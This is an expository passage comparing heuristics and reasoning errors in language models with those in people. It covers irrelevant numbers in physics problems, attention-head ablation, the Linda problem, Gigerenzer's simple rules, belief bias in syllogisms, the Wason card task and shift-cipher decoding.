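| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, did poorly on these requests, which require the model to reject the task. CORE-100 instead offers two actions, one of which works. Models were less likely to pass when a request contained more numbers.

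These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them. Every request was also impossible, so the test did not measure whether models would object to possible ones.

Wu and colleagues then asked the models about the relevant facts without the misleading task. The models often gave the right information, which the researchers take as evidence that they had the knowledge but did not apply it. But the researchers drew these cases from those in which a model had noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, so we would expect it to have the knowledge. The result is weaker evidence about models that never raised the problem.

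### Irrelevant numbers in word problems

Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the solution, so using all of them is usually a good heuristic. It can fail when a problem includes an irrelevant number. Suppose a child picks 20 apples and then 15 more, and three of the apples still have leaves on them. A solver that tries to use every number may subtract the three and answer 32 instead of 35.

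In 2023 Shi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant details to primary-school word problems lowered language models' accuracy. GSM-Symbolic, published by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2024, used templates to generate new versions of such problems. Accuracy varied between versions even though the structure of the problem stayed the same.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) present DECOY, a test that changes a detail in physics problems and proves that the right answer stays the same. They point out that earlier tests lacked this proof. DECOY has 155 families, each with four versions of one problem that differ in a single detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The versions differ only in the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. A computer algebra program checks that the floor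 area does not appear in the formula for the answer, ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 36 joules all four times, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor area as with the largest. Mishra and colleagues decided in advance to call a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the probability of the right answer by at least 39% from the first version (a drop of 0.5 in its natural logarithm).

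Of the 140 families in the main test, 50.0% were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only 25 families were sensitive for both, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem. In five families, the detail that changed was the unit of the relevant quantity, such as 200 watts written as 0.2 kilowatts. Without those five, 65 of 135 families (48%) were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B.

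### Numbers close to the answer

The largest effects of irrelevant numbers in Qwen2.5-7B came from numbers that nearly matched the right answer.

| Quantity asked for | Right answer | Irrelevant number | Probability of the right answer divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque on one system | 6.928 N·m | Torque on a separate system, 6.9 N·m | about 23,000 |
| Frequency | 1.592 Hz | Another frequency, 1.6 Hz | about 260 |
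| Centripetal force | 18 N | Wall temperature, 18 °C | about 10 |
| Kinetic energy | 36 J | Floor area, 80 m² | 2.8 |

A temperature can't be mistaken for a force, so the wall temperature case most clearly suggests that the model responded to the number 18 itself. But closeness mattered only for near matches. Across 100 families in which the irrelevant number had the same unit as the answer, the correlation between closeness and the size of the effect was 0.07.

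A large effect on confidence does not always matter in practice. In the torque problem, Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions incorrectly, and the probability of the right answer started at only about 2 in 10²⁰. It was this low partly because the researchers scored an exact piece of text, in which the unit had a different format from the model's. Dividing such a small probability by 23,000 has no visible effect. The model's answers did change, from 13.86 to 6.84 and then to 8 for the last two versions. The closest to correct was 6.84, which the model gave beside the near match.

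The test also counts the largest of three possible drops, so some families may qualify because of small fluctuations that any rewording would cause. The 50.0% is best read as the share of families with unstable confidence, not as an error rate.

### Switching off four attention heads

Mishra and colleagues looked for the source of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads. They chose 20 families with a large drop in confidence and an irrelevant number in the same unit as the answer, switched off four heads in layer 16 of the model's 28 and measured the drop again:

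recovery = change in the drop ÷ original drop

A recovery of 1 means the drop has disappeared. The average recovery was 1.87, so after the ablation the irrelevant number tended to raise the model's confidence in the right answer rather than lower it. With each family's recovery capped at 1, the average is 0.97, so the drop disappeared almost completely in nearly all families.

One of the four heads accounted for almost all of the recovery. Switching off that head alone gave a recovery of 1.85, while random changes of the same size gave 0.02. The ablation didn't seem to damage the model, since its accuracy on 40 other families went from 70.0% to 71.3%, but it didn't make the model noticeably better at physics.

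The overshoot makes it hard to say what the head does. If it only passed on the irrelevant number, switching it off should have made the four versions about equal. The head may instead normally counteract another part of the model that favours numbers already in the text.

The same method had no reliable effect in the other two models tested. The average recovery was 1.75 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an uncertainty range of −3.5 to 6.7, and 0.09 in a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1. All three models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025.

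Developers may be able to detect the problem without removing it. A simple classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's internal state before it answered ranked a sensitive family above a stable one 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word did so 73% of the time, but the test was too small to show which was better. The first classifier made its most confident mistakes on problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no number close to the answer.

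## Human heuristics and model heuristics on the same reasoning tasks

Mentioning a laboratory's floor area can change a language model's confidence in a physics answer that doesn't depend on the area. Irrelevant details sway people too, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why. Their theories can help researchers judge whether models and people make similar mistakes for similar reasons.

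### Heuristics inferred from errors

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge whether something belongs to a category by how well it fits their picture of that category. With availability, which here differs from the availability of a feature to a network, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they estimate a number by adjusting a starting value.

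Tversky and Kahneman considered these heuristics economical and usually effective, but prone to systematic errors. They compared them with judging distance by how sharp an object looks. *Judgment under Uncertainty* explains that people who rely on this cue often underestimate distances when visibility is good and overestimate them when it is poor, because haze makes objects look less sharp than they usually do at the same distance.

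Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example comes from their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. It describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

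That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If 20 of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are feminists, then Linda has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 1.5% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Even if all 20 were feminists, the two probabilities would only be equal.

Another group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged probability by resemblance. They then tried several ways to make the error less likely.

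| Version of the question | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" instead | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | 56% |
| Rate each statement, by graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Some people may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". The "whether or not" version rules out this reading, and fewer people made the error with it, but more than half still did. Doctors judging combinations of symptoms made the same error 91% of the time on average. When the researchers asked 62 of them how they had read the question, 60 gave the reading under which their answers were wrong.

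Gigerenzer objected that many such biases disappear when a problem uses frequencies instead of probabilities (Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). For Linda, the question would be how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that frequencies greatly reduce the error. They thought frequencies make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

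### Simple rules that predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, reject the idea that heuristics are always second-best. One of their examples is a fielder who catches a high ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder reaches the right place without calculating wind, spin or speed, much as the orbit network predicted positions without using the force.

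Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding which of two cities is larger. It checks cues one at a time, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the cue that is most often right when the cities differ on it. It picks the city with the positive value on the first cue that separates them and ignores the rest. An even simpler rule, tallying, counts the positive cues for each city without weighting them.

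Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test of these rules against multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each cue, on 20 real datasets. Each method learned from half of a dataset and predicted the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but both simple rules predicted the second half more accurately. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

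The explanation divides a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true value and a method's average estimate over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of the error and is the same for every method. In this invented example, the true value is 10, and each method learns from one of two equally likely samples.

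| Method | Estimates from the two samples | Bias² | Variance | Bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, small samples | 4 and 16 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Simple, small samples | 7 and 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Flexible, large samples | 9 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple, large samples | 8 and 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The simple method is wrong on average, but it predicts better than the flexible method when samples are small, because random variation in the sample affects it less. The flexible method predicts better with large samples. Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same trade-off when they fitted curves to 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves always fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best.

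They don't claim that simple rules always win. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a version that accounted for how the cues overlap, but in another it did better. They call a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits its environment.

This defence applies only partly to the shortcuts of neural networks. Gigerenzer and Brighton's tests drew the new cases from the same source as the old ones, as a held-out test does, so they didn't measure how well heuristics work when the environment changes. A shortcut can be ecologically rational at the hospital where a network was trained but fail at another. Networks also use simple features even when this makes their predictions worse, as in Shah's experiments with planted features.

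### The best use of limited computation

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offered another account in 2020, which they call resource-rational analysis. It treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. A simple way to write the idea is:

value of a strategy = expected benefit of its answers − cost of the thinking

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and each second of thought subtracts one point. A quick rule that is right 80% of the time and takes one second averages 80 − 1 = 79 points. A careful method that is right 95% of the time but takes 20 seconds averages 95 − 20 = 75, so the quick rule is better. If each second subtracted only half a point, the careful method would be better, averaging 85 points to the quick rule's 79.5.

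On this view, some errors are worth accepting for the sake of speed. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a stronger claim, that more thinking can lower accuracy even when there is no need to save time or effort. The two claims can be true of different problems. Griffiths, whom Collins quotes in *Tom Griffiths on Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, also explains Gigerenzer's argument in terms of the risk that a complex model will fit noise.

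### Syllogisms with believable conclusions

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on the same logic problems. A content effect is a difference in accuracy between problems that have the same logical form but are about different things.

One of their tasks used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students, but people often accept this argument. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic is the same.

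The researchers wrote 12 groups of four arguments, which combined valid and invalid logic with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They wrote new problems because the published ones might have been in the models' training data. In the main experiment, 625 people each answered one question from each of three tasks. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. The models did not write out their reasoning.

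People and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed, that is, when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. The researchers' statistical results imply these accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |

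A model that relied only on belief would score 100% when belief and logic agreed and 0% when they conflicted, while one that guessed would score 50% in both cases. PaLM 2-M was therefore relying heavily on belief. Flan-PaLM 2 was more sensitive to the logic, but it was still right only half the time when the two conflicted.

The models resembled people in more than their average results. People and most of the models made the error mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They were better at recognising valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Arguments that people often got wrong also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type. The models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

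An easier task used inferences such as "if seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are bigger than seas," which is valid even though it sounds absurd. People and models nearly always answered correctly, and the researchers found no reliable effect of content on accuracy.

### Choosing which cards to turn over

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the third task in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a card with D and without 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D but often add 3 instead of 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

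People do better when the rule is familiar, even though the logic is the same as with the letters and numbers. For example, if children may play games only after finishing their homework, a parent needs to check the child who is playing and the child whose homework isn't done.

Lampinen and colleagues used 12 realistic rules and 12 arbitrary ones, such as "cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion". Each answer had to be exactly two cards, which allowed six possible pairs, so guessing would be right 17% of the time.

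Most people did no better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, were right about 38% of the time on realistic rules and 16% on arbitrary ones. The rest were right about 12% and 8% of the time, partly because many chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The researchers then offered another 360 people 50 pence for a right answer, but this did not clearly improve the results.

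All the models also did better on realistic rules, although the evidence was weak for two of them. They were generally more accurate than people and made different errors. They were less likely than people to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, and more likely to choose a card that the "if" part doesn't cover, such as the F.

The models' accuracy also depended on how their answers were scored. The main results corrected for some answers being likely regardless of the question. Without this correction, one model was right more than 75% of the time on every type of rule, while several judged every syllogism valid. The content effect remained wherever a model's answers varied and it did better than chance, so the effect is better established than any particular accuracy figure.

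### Newer models and published problems

By 2025, the best models made almost no belief errors on simple syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
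| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |

Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, but the test probably exaggerates the effect in the weaker models. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words, and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agree" problems were invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflict" problems were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the "agree" problems and 26% on the "conflict" problems, a gap of 52 percentage points unrelated to belief. Lampinen's syllogisms avoid this problem because they have equal numbers of each type.

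Poddar and colleagues also adapted their problems from published psychology studies, so some may have been in the models' training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain all of the high scores, because the researchers added versions with nonsense words and reversed premises. But near-perfect accuracy on these problems is weaker evidence of good reasoning than the same accuracy on new ones.

A shared task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language researchers, penalised content effects directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from one of the teams, gives the scoring rule:

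score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when its content effect is zero, 56 when it is one point and 34 when it is five. A small bias therefore lowers the score far more than a few extra errors do, and a system that reasons well overall can still score low.

The same paper describes research that traced how language models judge syllogisms. A series of internal steps handled the logical form, but other attention heads added information about what is believable. This may explain how a model can be sensitive to both logic and belief.

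### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out the steps doesn't reliably remove the effect of belief. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were plausible. The written reasoning often ended in the same error as a direct answer. In one case, a model used the fact that birds aren't cows to judge whether an argument was valid.

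*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers a possible reason. When models strongly favoured an answer before reasoning, they tended to write fewer steps and give fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. This is only a correlation, and easy questions could produce both strong initial preferences and short explanations.

Removing the content first seems to work better. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each argument to its abstract structure substantially lowered content effects. When A replaces "students" and B replaces "people who read", there is little left to believe or disbelieve. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a large content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model, and better results when a logic program evaluated the argument. These methods show that a system built around a model can be less biased, without showing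 that the model itself has become less biased.

### A cipher that is easier when the answer is likely

People are unlikely to share some of the models' other errors. In a shift cipher, each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Jryy" decodes to "Well", because J moves back 13 places to W, r to e and y to l. Each coded text has one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded text is a sensible sentence.

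GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that it correctly decoded 51% of messages written in a simple cipher when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When it reversed a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. The likelihood of the input had less effect. When GPT-4 put sentences into the cipher, it was right for 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

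McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of ordinary text, where likely words are usually right. Bayes' rule shows how this can affect decoding:

support for an answer = how well it fits the coded letters × how likely it is as text

A perfect decoder would rule out every sentence but one, so it wouldn't matter how likely each sentence was to appear in ordinary text. But suppose a model processes the letters imprecisely, and the right answer fits them only four times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times as likely to appear in ordinary text, the model favors it by 100 to 4. Given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4's answer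 was fluent but mostly unrelated to the coded letters.

How common the task is also matters. A shift of 13 appears more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12 in internet text, and GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13. It also answered correctly when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

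McCoy and colleagues describe tasks like decoding a cipher as straightforward for people. People, like models, use context to guess words, for example when reading bad handwriting, and someone solving a cipher in a hurry might do the same. But a person with a pencil and a copy of the alphabet can decode a message letter by letter, which works equally well when the message is nonsense.

### The cipher test on a reasoning model

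A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller.

The model also wrote more when the answer was unlikely. In most tests it was about equally accurate on common and rare versions of a task, but it sometimes had to write more on the rare version. When it formed acronyms, it was right 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but it wrote far more before answering when it used the second. On harder tests, its accuracy on the two versions differed again. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them into alphabetical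 order better than into reverse order.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may drift towards likely text while it writes its reasoning, or it may be more likely to choose lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. Running a short program would avoid both problems, because a program shifts letters regardless of what they spell. o1 is an old model, and these results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

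### Where the causes match and where they differ

People and language models both learn in an environment where believable statements are usually true. Someone who hears an argument for an absurd conclusion is often right to reject it, since one of the premises is probably false. A model that assigns higher probability to believable conclusions predicts most text better. Relying on believability is a mistake only in the unusual case where the instructions are to accept the premises and judge the logic alone.

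The models may also have learned the error from people. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't tell whether their models had copied faulty human arguments or had developed the same bias because it helps them predict text. The cipher errors suggest that this kind of bias can arise without copying, since the internet probably contains few examples of ciphers wrongly decoded into fluent but unrelated sentences. To test which explanation holds for syllogisms, researchers would have to change the training text, for example by removing invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

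The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists two further sources of human-like biases. A model's architecture can make it sensitive to the order of information, and training on human ratings can strengthen biases that the raters share. Training on ratings would make models resemble people without any similarity in how they reason.

Limited effort explains human errors better than it explains model errors. A person can save time by judging a conclusion instead of working through the argument. A network of fixed size that answers in one step does the same amount of calculation whether it uses a heuristic or a careful method, so the resource-rational formula's penalty for extra computation doesn't apply. The network's layers still limit how much it can compute, and networks also tend to learn the easier rule first.

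Reasoning models are a closer match to people, because they can write more on harder questions. The slowest people did better on Wason's realistic rules, and o1 wrote more when the right answer was unlikely. But neither result shows how much extra thought helps. The slowest people may also have been better at logic, and o1 still did worst on the messages where it wrote the most.

People also learn by acting in the world. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a person can imagine turning over a card, and that gestures sometimes help people reason. The fielder's heuristic depends on having a body, since running changes the angle at which the fielder sees the ball. A model trained only on text may have learned descriptions of these actions, but it has not learned by performing them.

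### What similar errors can show

People and models can make similar errors through different processes. Any solver that gives weight to both logic and belief will do worse when the two conflict, whatever process it uses. People and models also struggled with the same arguments, which is stronger evidence of a shared process, but this may be because some arguments are harder for almost any solver, for example because their logical form is more complicated.

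Lampinen and colleagues show that a single network can produce both biased and consistent answers. The same mix in people therefore doesn't by itself show that they have two reasoning systems, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and logical, as psychologists have argued from belief bias and Wason's task. People may still have two systems, and Lampinen and colleagues note that control of reasoning in the brain seems to depend mostly on areas outside the language system.

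A content effect doesn't prove that a model can't reason, since people show the effect too. But a model's answer is no more reliable because people make the same error. Human performance is also a poor guide to what models will find difficult. People recognise silhouettes that image networks fail to recognise, yet more than a quarter of people get the car wash question wrong by choosing to walk.

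Tests with unusual content can reveal differences between people and models that average scores don't show. Lampinen and colleagues recombined parts of realistic rules into new ones, such as a rule that doctors must have a parachute. People did poorly on these rules, while the models scored well above chance and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the original rules. Both people and models had found realistic rules easier than arbitrary ones, but familiar words seem to have helped the models even when the rule made no sense.
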